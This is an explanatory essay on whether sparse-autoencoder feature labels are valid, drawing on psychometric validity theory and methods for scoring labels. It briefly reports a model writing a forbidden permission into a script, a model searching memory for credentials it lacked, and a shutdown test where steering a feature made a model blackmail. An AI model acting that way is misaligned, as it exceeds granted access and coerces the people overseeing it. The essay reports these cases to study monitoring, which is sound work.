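# When is a feature label valid? Evidence from a feature's inputs and from its effects on outputs

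## Features, labels and the two things a label can claim

Interpretability is the branch of machine learning that studies how neural networks arrive at their outputs. One widespread method for language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, breaks a model's internal state into small units called features. Each feature gets a short description, called a label, such as "plants" or "the first word in a sentence". A feature can be a single neuron or a direction in the model's internal state that a second, smaller network has picked out. A large model has too many features for people to describe by hand, so another language model usually writes the labels.

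Most labels come from looking at the text that makes a feature active. People then use the same labels to predict or change what the model will write. But a label that fits a feature's inputs may not describe its effect on the output. Knowing how a language model turns input into output helps explain why.

### From tokens to logits

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it scores every token in its vocabulary as a candidate for the next position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this computation as a running sum. The model first converts each token into a vector, a list of numbers with hundreds of entries in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones. The vector then passes through a stack of layers (GPT-3, from 2020, has 96). Each layer has an attention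 part, which carries information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each token's vector separately.

Each part computes something from the vector and adds the result to it, so at any depth the vector equals the token's original vector plus everything the layers have added so far. Elhage and colleagues call this running sum the residual stream.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the residual stream by its output matrix, also called the unembedding, which has one column of numbers for each token in the vocabulary. This produces raw scores called logits, which a standard formula converts into probabilities. If a middle layer adds a vector to the stream, that vector stays in the sum and, leaving aside a rescaling step, directly raises the logits of tokens whose columns point in a similar direction. The vector also affects the output indirectly,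 because every later layer takes the stream containing it as input.

### Neurons and sparse autoencoders

The MLP part of a layer consists of neurons. A neuron computes one number, its activation, from the residual stream. It then multiplies a fixed vector by this activation and adds the result back to the stream. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) describe a neuron as a "context-gated steering vector" because the context determines how much of the fixed vector is added.

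Neurons long looked like poor candidates for labels. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A common hypothesis for such mixtures is superposition, in which a model represents more properties of text than it has neurons and so gives each property its own combination of neurons. Recent work suggests that neurons are better candidates than they seemed. Shone and Dunlap report that neurons rarely add two unrelated concepts to the stream at once, and *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) finds that neurons are sparse and predictable and can be described concisely. But superposition led much of the field to look for better units than neurons, and it settled on the sparse autoencoder as the tool for finding them.

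A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that researchers train to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few features out of thousands. Bricken and colleagues took a layer of 512 neurons, trained SAEs on 8 billion samples of its activations, and concentrated on one SAE with 4,096 features. Let $\mathbf{x}$ be the vector of activations at one token. The SAE's encoder computes an activation for each feature $i$:

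$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathbf{w}_i \cdot (\mathbf{x} - \mathbf{b}) + c_i\big)$$

Here $\mathbf{w}_i$ is the feature's encoder vector, $\mathbf{b}$ and $c_i$ are constants that the SAE learns, and ReLU turns every negative number into zero. The decoder then builds an approximation of the original vector:

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b} + \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

The vector $\mathbf{d}_i$ is the feature's decoder direction. In plain words, the encoder determines when a feature is active and how strongly, and the decoder determines what the feature adds. Training adjusts all these numbers to make the following quantity small, on average over many tokens:

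$$\lVert \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})$$

The squared term penalises poor reconstruction. The sum penalises activity, with $\lambda$ setting the strength of the penalty, and so keeps most features at zero on any given token. Newer SAEs often enforce sparsity in other ways, such as keeping only a fixed number of features per token (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026, *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies).

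The SAE is a tool for analyzing the model and isn't used when the model runs normally. A feature "adds" its decoder direction only in the sense that the model's own vector contains roughly that amount of that direction.

The equations also contain two vectors for each feature. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, note that earlier work usually identified a feature with its decoder direction alone, and they treat it instead as a pair, $\mathbf{w}_i$ and $\mathbf{d}_i$. The equations don't require the two to point the same way, although Liu and Deng found them closely aligned in SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models. Even if they were perfectly aligned, knowing what activates a feature would not be enough to know its effect on the output. A feature's activation at a token depends only on what the model has computed up to that point, while its effect also depends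 on the later layers and the output matrix. The training objective contains no term for that effect, which Bricken and colleagues saw as an advantage because the effects could then serve as an independent check on the features.

### How a feature gets its label

An SAE returns thousands of features, identified only by number. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) calls the usual method for describing features MaxAct. It starts by running the language model over a large collection of text and recording how active each feature is at each token. For each feature, a program then picks out the passages with the highest activations and gives them, along with the activation at each token, to a second language model, the explainer. The explainer writes a line about what the passages have in common, which becomes the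 feature's label.

A label can be based on little evidence. Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features, draws its passages from a sample of 25,000 sequences of 128 tokens, about 3.2 million tokens in all, but its explainer is given only the five passages with the highest activations. These may not be typical. Bricken and colleagues found a feature for Arabic script where 98% of the tokens with an activation above 5 were Arabic, compared with 25% of the tokens where the feature was barely active. The top passages alone would not include those weaker cases.

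Some set-ups therefore show the explainer a wider sample. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), the explainer gets up to ten of the passages that activate the feature most, plus five from each quarter of the activation range. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the explainer ten documents that activate the feature and ten that do not, with the active tokens marked. It also tells the explainer to read the words before the marked tokens, since the feature may respond to a pattern that began earlier.

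These refinements improve only the description of when a feature is active. In all these set-ups, the explainer receives text and activations, but no data on how the feature affects the model's predictions. Yet its label is usually a noun phrase, such as "Arabic script" or "business competition", that doesn't indicate whether it describes a cause of the feature's activity or a consequence of it.

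### Input claims and output claims

Lamsiyah and colleagues treat a feature description as a hypothesis, and they separate descriptions that predict what activates a feature from descriptions that predict what it contributes to the generated text. A label can contain both. Its input claim describes the text that activates the feature. This claim is wrong if the feature stays at zero on such text or is just as active on unrelated text, and researchers can score it on passages withheld from the explainer. Its output claim describes what the feature makes the model more or less likely to produce. To test this claim, researchers intervene on the feature, for example by raising its activation artificially (steering) or removing it (ablation), and observe what the model writes.

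The distinction hardly matters for the Arabic feature, because a single noun phrase can state both the input claim and the output claim. Arabic text activates the feature, its decoder direction raises the logits of Arabic characters, and the model got worse at predicting Arabic when Bricken and colleagues removed the feature. One would expect this of a property that persists through a text, since Arabic is usually followed by more Arabic.

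Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe a feature that activates most strongly on passages about competition in business and finance, but promotes the concept of war in the model's output. The two are related because a language model predicts the next token, and in an article about tariffs or a takeover, "war" is a likely next word after "trade" or "bidding". Gur-Arieh and colleagues conclude that the feature promotes war in business and social settings, as in "trade war", "bidding war" and "culture war", and that finding this requires looking at both the feature's inputs and its effects on outputs.

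The usual pipeline would probably label this feature "business competition", which is accurate as an input claim. But someone who took it as an output claim would expect boosting the feature to produce more text about markets and rivals, when it actually produces text about war. The label "war" describes that effect, but a reader relying on it would look for the feature in reports of battles, which are not the passages that activate it most.

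The combined label is probably the best one when the model runs normally, but it goes beyond the two observations behind it. The activating passages show when the feature is active, and the promoted tokens show which way it pushes the output. Neither shows that the model writes "trade war" more often because of this feature. The combined label could also mislead someone who steers the model. If a researcher switches the feature on by hand in the middle of a recipe, the encoder no longer determines whether the feature is active, and there is no business context for "war" to attach to. The plain label "war" might then predict the effect better.

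The problem is deciding what evidence a label needs before anyone should rely on it, since its input claim can hold while its output claim fails, or the reverse. One could call a label valid when either claim passes its test, or only when both do. One could also call a label valid only for a particular use, rather than in general.

### What depends on the label

Bricken and colleagues hoped that a good set of features would let people monitor a model for particular features, change its behaviour predictably, and show which properties of a text it uses to produce an answer. Safety assessments of commercial models now use feature labels for these purposes, and each use depends on the label in a different way.

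Monitoring means tracking a feature's activation while the model runs and raising an alarm when it is high. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) lists monitoring from the inside as a current priority of the interpretability team at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, partly because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. The person who reads the alarm wants to know what the model is doing, so an input claim alone is not enough. The 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's report on its pre-release tests, describes a "policy violation" feature that was active when the model tried to write a forbidden permission into a script. The feature was also active when the model conceded that the block on this was appropriate, so an alarm with that label would have gone off both times.

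Steering relies on the output claim, and a label based on activating text can suggest the wrong effect. The same system card describes an episode in which the model searched a computer's memory for login credentials it lacked, while a feature labelled "unsafe and risky code" was active. When Anthropic strongly amplified this feature, the searching mostly stopped, and the model often flagged the task as unsafe and refused to continue, although the label would lead one to expect more risky behaviour.

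An explanation of a particular answer needs to claim both that the feature was active on the prompt and that it contributed to the output. In a preliminary note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), Goel, Kauvar and Turner asked a model for the colour of grass. Two of the features active on the prompt looked like "green" features, judging by the passages that activated them and the tokens they directly promoted. Inhibiting one changed the answer from green to red, while inhibiting the other had no effect on the answer. The second feature did affect the answer when the question was about the hexadecimal code for green, the notation web pages use for colours. An explanation of the grass answer could easily have named the wrong feature if it had cited a "green" feature just because it was active.

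The note reports the same difficulty in a higher-stakes case, a safety test in which an AI assistant that is about to be shut down has the means to blackmail the person responsible. The model under test, Claude Haiku 4.5, generally refused to do so. Several features appeared from the standard evidence to concern desperation, but only one of them led the model to blackmail when used for steering.

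## What validity means in psychological measurement

Psychologists faced a similar problem long before anyone labelled features. Two questionnaires can both appear to measure anxiety, judging by their questions, yet disagree about who is anxious. Nobody can observe anxiety directly to check either one. Psychologists developed the theory of validity in response to such cases.

Three American professional bodies, for educational research, psychology and educational measurement, jointly publish testing standards that define validity as how far evidence and theory support a particular interpretation of test scores for a particular use. *Evaluating test validity* (Shepard, 2016) describes this definition as a consensus after a century of disagreement. The validity of a vocabulary test therefore depends on how its scores are interpreted and used. There may be good evidence for reading a high score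 as "this child knows many English words" but little for reading it as "this child is intelligent".

### Constructs and the network around them

A test is easy to validate when its scores can be compared with the outcome it is meant to predict. For example, an employer who selects factory workers with a wooden block puzzle can check whether those with higher scores do better work. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) dealt with the harder case, in which there is no adequate criterion to compare scores with. They called an attribute like anxiety a construct, meaning an attribute that psychologists postulate in people and assume is reflected in test performance.

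Their example is an imaginary test, X, whose scores correlate .50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed a psychology exam. (A correlation of 1 means that two measures rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means that they have no linear relation.) That correlation is enough for someone who only wants to predict sweating, but it doesn't establish that X measures proneness to anxiety. X might instead measure academic ambition, since ambitious students would also sweat at the news. More results can help decide between these interpretations. X also correlates .45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and .68 with an existing anxiety scale, but hardly at all with social class or career aims. Proneness to anxiety would explain this pattern, while academic ambition should have produced some correlation with career aims.

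Cronbach and Meehl called the system of laws that generates such predictions a nomological network. The laws can connect constructs with observations, constructs with other constructs, or observations with each other, and at least some must involve observations. A construct gets its meaning from its place in this network, so anyone who proposes an interpretation has to state the network behind it. If one psychologist uses "aggressiveness" for open assault and another also counts repressed hostility, they can disagree about whether the same result shows that a test measures aggressiveness.

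When a prediction fails, the test may not measure the construct, the network may be wrong, or the experiment may have been flawed. Researchers can revise the interpretation or the network, but Cronbach and Meehl required them to test the revision on fresh data. They also wrote that "one does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." Researchers can draw several inferences from one test, some valid and others not.

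Most of the evidence in their paper is correlational, but they considered a retest after an experimental intervention more powerful than one after uncontrolled experience. Coaching, for instance, can raise pupils' scores on an intelligence test. The higher scores support the test's validity if the pupils' schoolwork also improves, and count against it if only the scores rise.

### Reliability and the ceiling it sets

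Reliability is the consistency of a measurement. In *From Prompts to Constructs*, a review of psychological research on language models, Lin (2027) distinguishes three forms: stable scores across repetitions of the test, agreement between equivalent versions of it, and agreement among the questions within it. Measurements of language models can be very unreliable. In one experiment Lin describes, many of the models' apparent moral preferences reversed when researchers renamed the two options in a moral dilemma from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)".

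In the standard model of test scores, a score is the sum of a stable part and a random error. A test's reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from the stable part. Let $\rho_X$ and $\rho_Y$ be the reliabilities of two measures, and let $r_T$ be the correlation between their stable parts. If the errors are unrelated to each other and to the stable parts, the correlation that a researcher observes is

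$$r_{XY} = r_T\,\sqrt{\rho_X\,\rho_Y}$$

Since $r_T$ cannot exceed 1, the observed correlation cannot exceed the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. With reliabilities of .64 and .81, the ceiling is .80 × .90 = .72, even if both tests measure exactly the same thing, because random error doesn't correlate with anything. This is what people usually mean when they say that reliability limits validity. But a reliable measure isn't necessarily valid. For example, the number of letters in a person's surname can be counted very reliably, but it doesn't measure any trait.

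Correlations can also put bounds on how much of a score reflects the construct, because the square of a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common. In another of Cronbach and Meehl's examples, creativity is defined to exclude knowledge. If a creativity test correlates .40 with an arithmetic test, at least 16% of its reliable variation does not reflect creativity. If it also correlates .60 with performance on a laboratory problem that calls for creativity, 36% is a tentative lower bound for the share that does. The two correlations therefore leave a wide range, from 36% to 84%, for the share that reflects creativity.

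### Convergence, discrimination and shared method

Two measures can agree simply because they are nearly identical. *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) therefore places reliability and validity on one continuum, where reliability is agreement between methods that are as similar as possible and validity is agreement between methods that are as different as possible.

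Campbell and Fiske treated every test as a combination of a trait and a method, both of which affect the scores. In a 1920 study, ratings of teachers' intelligence correlated .63 with ratings of their voice quality. The two qualities are unlikely to be so closely related, so the raters' general opinion of each teacher probably influenced all their ratings, which psychologists call a halo effect. To detect such effects, Campbell and Fiske asked for at least two traits, each measured by at least two methods. Measures of the same trait should agree across methods (convergent validity), and measures of different traits should agree less (discriminant validity).

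Take two traits, sociability and diligence, and two methods, a questionnaire that people fill in about themselves and ratings by their friends. Suppose that half the variation in every score comes from the trait and 30% from the method, such as a habit of describing oneself favourably. The remaining 20% is random error. Suppose also that the two traits correlate .20 with each other and that the two method effects are unrelated to each other and to the traits. These invented figures determine every entry in the matrix:

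| | Sociability, questionnaire | Diligence, questionnaire | Sociability, friends | Diligence, friends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Sociability, questionnaire** | (.80) | | | |
| **Diligence, questionnaire** | .40 | (.80) | | |
| **Sociability, friends** | .50 | .10 | (.80) | |
| **Diligence, friends** | .10 | .50 | .40 | (.80) |

The numbers in parentheses are reliabilities, which equal .50 + .30 because repeating the same test reproduces the effect of the method along with the trait. The two entries of .50 are the convergent evidence, because the questionnaire and the friends agree moderately about who is sociable and who is diligent. Where both trait and method differ, only the correlation between the traits remains, and the entry is .50 × .20 = .10. Where the traits differ but the method is the same, the method adds .30, for a total of .40. Both entries compare the same two traits, so the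 gap between .40 and .10 is the shared method variance. Discrimination holds here because .50 is higher than both .10 and .40. Campbell and Fiske also required that the traits show the same pattern of relations whichever methods are used, but testing this takes at least three traits.

If the trait instead accounts for only 20% of the variation and the method for 60%, reliability is still .80. But the correlation between methods for the same trait drops to .20, while the correlation between sociability and diligence on the same questionnaire rises to .64. A psychologist who had only the questionnaire would see two reliable, correlated scales and might mistake the effect of the method for a shared trait, such as good character.

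Campbell and Fiske reproduce results from a 1934 study of schoolchildren by Kelley and Krey, in which classmates' ratings of courtesy correlated .74 with their ratings of honesty, but only .13 with a word-association test of courtesy. In the literature Campbell and Fiske reviewed, measures rarely met all the requirements.

A lack of convergence doesn't show what went wrong. Campbell and Fiske list three possibilities: neither method measures the trait, only one of them does, or the trait is not a single thing. Discrimination is harder to establish than convergence. Two clearly different methods are enough to show convergence, but a researcher can show that a trait is distinct only from the other traits in the matrix. Campbell and Fiske point out that social poise is probably easy to tell apart from an interest in art, but the comparison that matters is with leadership.

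### Interpretation, use and cause

Cronbach and Meehl listed construct validity as one of four types. In *Validity*, Messick (1987) argued that it is the only type, and that researchers should treat every other kind of evidence as part of it. Messick's 1989 version of this theory shaped the current American testing standards. On this account, validity is a judgement about how well evidence and theory justify both the interpretation of a score and the actions based on it. Validity is a matter of degree, and Messick (1990) notes in *Validity of Test Interpretation and Use* that new findings can strengthen or undermine it.

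In *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), Messick names two main threats to validity. The first is construct underrepresentation, where a test is too narrow and misses part of the construct. The second is construct-irrelevant variance, where scores also reflect something other than the construct. For example, a history exam written in difficult prose partly measures reading ability, so poor readers score lower than their knowledge of history deserves.

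Messick also observed that general evidence about what a score means may not show that the test is relevant or useful for a particular purpose. Cizek (2015), in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, objects to using one word for both because supporting a meaning and supporting a use are incompatible concerns. The objection has some merit for feature labels, since an accurate description of what activates a feature can be a poor guide to steering it.

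Messick's framework is so broad that it gives little guidance on where to begin. *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores* (Kane, 2013) offers a more workable approach, in which researchers write out the inferences that lead from the observed answers to the final decision and then examine each one. For example, a college that uses an algebra test to place students in courses assumes that they would do about as well on other questions of the same kind, that such questions reflect skill in algebra, and that students with this skill will cope with the course. Good evidence for the first two assumptions is not evidence for the third. Kane considers an interpretation or use valid if its proponents state it clearly and have appropriate evidence for it, but not if it depends on a doubtful inference.

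Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, reject much of this. They hold that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the test's results. Correlation alone is not enough. Among schoolchildren, shoe size correlates with vocabulary because both increase with age, but vocabulary doesn't affect shoe size, so shoe size is not a valid measure of vocabulary. Under this definition, a test is either valid or not, and a noisy test can still be valid. Its reliability limits how precisely it measures the attribute and how strongly its scores can correlate with anything else.

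Psychologists can rarely observe the attribute or change it at will, so it is hard to show that it exists and causes the score. Borsboom and colleagues want validation research to study how the attribute affects the score rather than how it relates to other attributes. This advice is sensible but hard to follow with human subjects. Psychologists often don't follow the older advice either. Schimmack, in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, argues that few researchers use nomological networks to quantify construct validity, and that the validity of many popular measures is therefore unknown.

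### From benchmarks to features

AI researchers have recently applied this theory to benchmarks, the standard sets of questions they use to test language models. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, cites several position papers that call for this, including one by Salaudeen and colleagues from the same year. Kearns also gives an example of what can go wrong without it. The "capabilities" that social scientists' statistical models extract from benchmark scores often turn out to be proxies for the size of the language model.

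Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, compares the theories and prefers Cronbach and Meehl's for benchmarks. The causal definition would require an ability such as reasoning to exist inside the model, and it is unclear what that would mean. Freiesleben considers interpretability as a source of the missing evidence, but finds that its results so far mainly concern narrow concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge or addition. Many feature labels name such narrow concepts, so the objection applies less strongly to them than to benchmarks.

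Messick explicitly allowed scores to describe objects as well as people, so nothing in the theory rules out features. Its parts correspond to features in two ways, depending on whether the feature is the measuring instrument or the thing under study:

| | A questionnaire | A feature as the instrument | A label under test |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What is measured** | a person | the model's internal state at one token | a feature and its label |
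| **Test** | the questions | the encoder or neuron that computes the activation | a scoring method, such as a check on withheld passages |
| **Score** | the person's total | the activation | the label's score |
| **Construct** | anxiety | a concept, such as Arabic script | how well the label describes the feature |
| **Interpretation** | "a high total means an anxious person" | the label, read as "a high activation means Arabic script" | "a high score means a correct label" |

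Messick's two threats have plain equivalents in the middle column. A feature labelled "Arabic script" underrepresents its construct if it stays at zero on much Arabic text, and it has construct-irrelevant variance if it is also active on Russian. Campbell and Fiske's warning about methods applies to the right-hand column. If two scoring methods use passages from the same collection and the same language model as judge, some of their agreement may come from that shared material and judge. An input test and an output test have much less in common, but whether they measure the same thing is an open question.

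Not every label needs construct validation. Anyone can check whether a passage contains Arabic script, so Cronbach and Meehl would treat that as an ordinary criterion. But labels such as "desperation" and "policy violation" do need it. "Policy violation" could mean that the text discusses a violation, that the model recognises one, or that the model is about to commit one. Each reading belongs to a different network and leads to different predictions. The label doesn't specify which reading its author meant, so people who rely on it may each assume a different one.

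Kane's method is useful here because it shows how many assumptions the use of a label depends on. Someone who relies on a label written from five passages to steer a model assumes that the passages are typical of the text that activates the feature, that the label names what they have in common, that the feature promotes the same concept in the output, and that it still does so when its activation is set by hand. The usual labelling pipeline provides evidence for at most the first two assumptions.

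### Where the analogy strains

People who retake a test get somewhat different scores each time. A feature's activation on a given text is the same on every run, apart from tiny rounding differences, so its test-retest reliability is nearly perfect, but this is little evidence that it is a good measure. Inconsistency comes instead from the sample of passages, the explainer's choice of words and the training of the SAE. If a second explainer would write a different label from the same passages, the label is unreliable even though the activations are consistent.

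Interpretability researchers also have more access than psychologists do. They can read every weight that determines a feature's activation, change the text one word at a time, and set the activation to any value. The closest equivalent in Cronbach and Meehl's paper is Porteus's finding that patients who had undergone brain surgery did worse on his maze test but not on conventional verbal tests. He took this as evidence that the maze test was the better measure of planning. Such experiments are routine with a language model, so researchers can directly test Borsboom and colleagues' causal condition, for example by translating an Arabic passage into English and checking whether the activation disappears. But the weights are thousands of numbers, and even with full access to them, researchers still have to show that a phrase like "policy violation" describes what the weights do.

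A larger difference is that a feature also affects the output. It is like a thermostat, which responds to the temperature and also turns on the heating. In Borsboom and colleagues' definition, the attribute causes the score. This fits the claim about a feature's inputs but not the claim about its effects on outputs, where the activation is the cause. Lin describes a similar double role in psychological experiments on language models, where the same response often serves as both a measurement and the outcome of an experiment. Lin argues that such research has to meet both psychometric standards for what a score means and the separate standards for claims about cause and effect.

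Finally, an SAE partly creates the units that it measures, since changing its size or training penalty divides the same layer into different features. Neurons don't have this problem, because they are part of the model. Psychologists face a similar problem in factor analysis, which summarises many test scores with a few underlying factors. Cronbach and Meehl thought that anyone who regards such factors as real dimensions of personality has a substantial burden of proof. The alternative is to treat the factors as a convenient frame of reference and prefer whichever ones support the most inferences.

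This matters little for the input claim, because Arabic text exists whatever the SAE does, and an artificial instrument can still detect it. It matters much more when someone takes a label to name something that the model itself uses, as in "the model represents desperation here". On Cronbach and Meehl's more relaxed view, that statement is acceptable as long as its predictions keep coming true. On the causal definition, the representation also has to exist in the model. A feature that appears in one SAE but not in another trained on the same layer is weak evidence that the representation exists.

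## Testing a label against the inputs that activate the feature

Researchers can test whether a label describes the inputs that activate a feature by running new passages through the model and comparing the feature's activations with those a reader would predict from the label. People can do this for a few dozen features but not for millions, so in practice a language model makes the predictions. The label's score depends heavily on which passages the test includes and what counts as a correct prediction.

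### Simulation scoring

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to label every neuron in GPT-2 XL, a much smaller model from 2019. Later work builds on their method, published in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. According to Atkinson and Feucht's course notes, *Automated Interpretability* (2024), GPT-4 wrote each label from the 20 passages, out of 50,000, that activated the neuron most. Another instance of GPT-4, the simulator, then predicted the neuron's activation at each token of some test passages, using only the label and the text.

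The score is the correlation between the true activations $a_t$ and the predicted activations $\hat{a}_t$, taken over all tokens $t$ in the test passages, where a bar marks an average:

$$r = \frac{\sum_t (a_t - \bar{a})(\hat{a}_t - \bar{\hat{a}})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t - \bar{a})^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_t (\hat{a}_t - \bar{\hat{a}})^2}}$$

Suppose a test passage has five tokens with true activations 0, 0, 8, 0, 2, and the simulator predicts 0, 1, 9, 0, 0. Both lists average 2. Subtracting 2 from every number gives −2, −2, 6, −2, 0 for the true values and −2, −1, 7, −2, −2 for the predictions. The products of the pairs add up to 4 + 2 + 42 + 4 + 0 = 52, and the squares add up to 48 for the true values and 62 for the predictions. The score is therefore 52 / √(48 × 62), or about 0.95.

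The correlation is nearly perfect mainly because of the third token, which contributes 42 of the 52 points in the numerator. The simulator missed the weak activation at the fifth token and predicted one at the second token that wasn't there. Judged only on whether each token activates the neuron, it found one of the two active tokens, and only one of its two positive predictions was right. These errors barely lower the correlation because it depends mostly on the peaks.

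The score also depends on the choice of passages. A typical neuron is rarely very active, so a random sample of text contains few activations to predict. Bills and colleagues therefore also reported scores on a mixture of top-activating and random passages. More than 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons had labels that scored at least .8, which OpenAI took to mean that the label accounted for most of the neuron's top-activating behaviour. The vast majority of labels scored poorly, and the average in layer 10 was .147.

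### Detection and fuzzing

Simulation takes a lot of compute because the simulator has to produce a number for every token. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* that most of this computation is unnecessary for SAE features. These features are zero on almost all text, so a label that separates the passages that activate a feature from those that don't describes most of the feature's behavior. They introduced several tests based on this idea that need less compute, and two have become standard.

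In detection, a language model reads the label and a handful of passages, and judges which passages activate the feature. In fuzzing, some tokens in each passage are marked, and the model judges whether they fit the label. The marked tokens activate the feature in positive examples but not in negative ones. Researchers usually report balanced accuracy for both tests, which is the average of the share of positive examples the model accepts and the share of negative examples it rejects, so guessing gives .50.

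Paulo and colleagues estimated that scoring 100,000 features on 100 passages each, with Llama 3.1 70B as the judge, would cost $588 for detection and $676 for fuzzing, compared with $3,600 for the cheapest form of simulation. The two cheaper methods seem to agree with people about as well as simulation does, or better. Across 81 labels that people also rated, the rank correlation with the human ratings was .69 for fuzzing, .60 for simulation and .59 for detection.

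A label can score well on fuzzing but poorly on detection if it identifies the right tokens but not the contexts in which they activate the feature. One feature had a label about verbs that connect a subject with further details, usually in formal or descriptive writing. It scored .90 on fuzzing, because the judge recognised a marked "is" as such a verb. It scored only .43 on detection, because such verbs also appear in many passages that don't activate the feature.

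### Texts written from the label

A generation test uses the label to produce new passages instead of using existing ones, as detection and fuzzing do. A language model writes passages that should activate the feature if the label is right, and the researcher runs them through the model under study to check whether the feature activates. Summarize and Score, a 2023 method that Atkinson and Feucht describe, compares texts written to fit the label with texts unrelated to it. The score is the difference in average activation between the two sets, measured in standard deviations of the activation.

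In 2024, EleutherAI, the non-profit research group that developed detection and fuzzing, tried generation on 300 labels for GPT-2 features, with ten new passages for each label. For a significant fraction of the labels, the passages did not activate the feature. EleutherAI suggests that either the model that wrote the passages was too weak or the labels left out context that the feature needs. Tests on existing passages can easily miss such an omission.

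### All and only the right texts

A label such as "years between 2000 and 2003" can be read as a strict claim that the neuron is active on all mentions of those years and on nothing else. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested the labels of Bills and colleagues against this standard, and also tested them by intervening on the neurons. They randomly sampled 300 of the roughly 1,700 neurons whose labels had the highest simulation scores, .8 or above.

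The researchers needed two sets of sentences for each neuron. For the "all" part, they used GPT-3.5 to list 20 words or phrases that fit the label and put each into a sentence. For the "only" part, they searched a large body of text for words that activated the neuron and used GPT-3.5 to classify whether each one fit the label. They checked the sentences by hand and removed wrong or ambiguous ones.

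Precision, the share of words fitting the label that activated the neuron, averaged .64. Recall, the share of activating words that the label covered, averaged .50. In one precision error, a neuron labelled "days of the week" was active on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday". In another, a neuron labelled "color-related words" was active on "violet" and "pink" but not on "magenta". The labels still carried some information about their neurons, since their combined score was .56, against zero for labels paired with random neurons.

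The combined score also had a correlation of −.1 with the simulation score. This is less damning than it sounds, because every neuron in the sample had a simulation score between .8 and 1, which left little variation to correlate with. The test is also strict in counting any activation above zero, however small. But Huang and colleagues show with a simple calculation that simulation scoring can miss large errors. Take a neuron that is active only on "2000" and has the label "the years 2000 and 2001". Half of what the label covers is wrong. The simulation score will reveal this only if "2001" turns up among the test passages, which in this data were five top-activating passages and five random ones. The top five can't contain a "2001" without a "2000" to activate the neuron. If a fraction $p$ of all passages contain "2001", the chance that at least one of the five random ones does is

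$$1 - (1-p)^5 \approx 5p$$

If $p$ is one in 10,000, that chance is one in 2,000. In the test by Huang and colleagues, half the sentences for the "all" part would contain "2001".

Strict tests also show that many labels are vague. Huang and colleagues quote the label "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", which leaves it unclear whether a question mark should activate the neuron. More than 30% of the labels contain the phrase "related to". Precision and recall for such a label depend on how the person or model running the test interprets it.

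### Broad and narrow labels

EleutherAI gives the example of a feature that is active on the word "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word 'stop'" is too broad for this feature, and "'stop' after 'don't'" is too narrow. Suppose that half the activating passages contain "don't stop" and half "won't stop", that a judge applies each label without mistakes, and that a model asked to write sentences with "stop" uses one of the two phrases a tenth of the time. The two labels would then score as follows:

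| Test | "the word 'stop'" | "'stop' after 'don't'" |
|---|---|---|
| Detection, random passages as negatives | 1.00 | .75 |
| Detection, negatives that all contain "stop" | .50 | .75 |
| Generation: share of new texts that activate the feature | .10 | 1.00 |
| Recall: share of activating passages the label covers | 1.00 | .50 |

With random passages as negatives, the broad label gets a perfect score because "stop" hardly ever occurs in them, but it does no better than guessing when the negatives contain the word. The generation test gives the broad label a very low score, but it does not reveal that the narrow label is too narrow, since every sentence with "don't stop" activates the feature. A researcher who used only one of these tests would accept whichever kind of error that test misses.

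Random negatives are still common because they are easy to collect. Paulo and colleagues point out that most features are active on less than 0.1% of text, so a random passage seldom contains the relevant word, and the test can't show whether the feature responds to the word everywhere or only in a certain context. Harder negatives can be passages that activate a neighbouring feature, one with a similar decoder direction, but not the feature itself. These passages tend to be about nearly the same thing as those that activate the feature.

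The result of a test depends on the scoring formula as well as the passages. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) starts with a concept that correctly describes a neuron, then makes it too broad by marking random inputs as containing it, or too narrow by removing the mark from some inputs that do contain it. A sound score should fall in both cases, but most of the scores compared failed to do so in at least one.

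How broad a label is also depends on how the explainer's examples are chosen. Paulo and colleagues compared labels written from the top-activating passages with labels written from a sample of the whole activation range, on more than 500 features. Labels from the top passages were better at excluding inactive text, but they missed many of the weaker activations and scored lower on average. For one feature, the top passages led to a label about buffers, meaning things that separate or protect, which scored .74 on detection. The wider sample led to a label that also covered "buff" and the television character Buffy, which scored .93.

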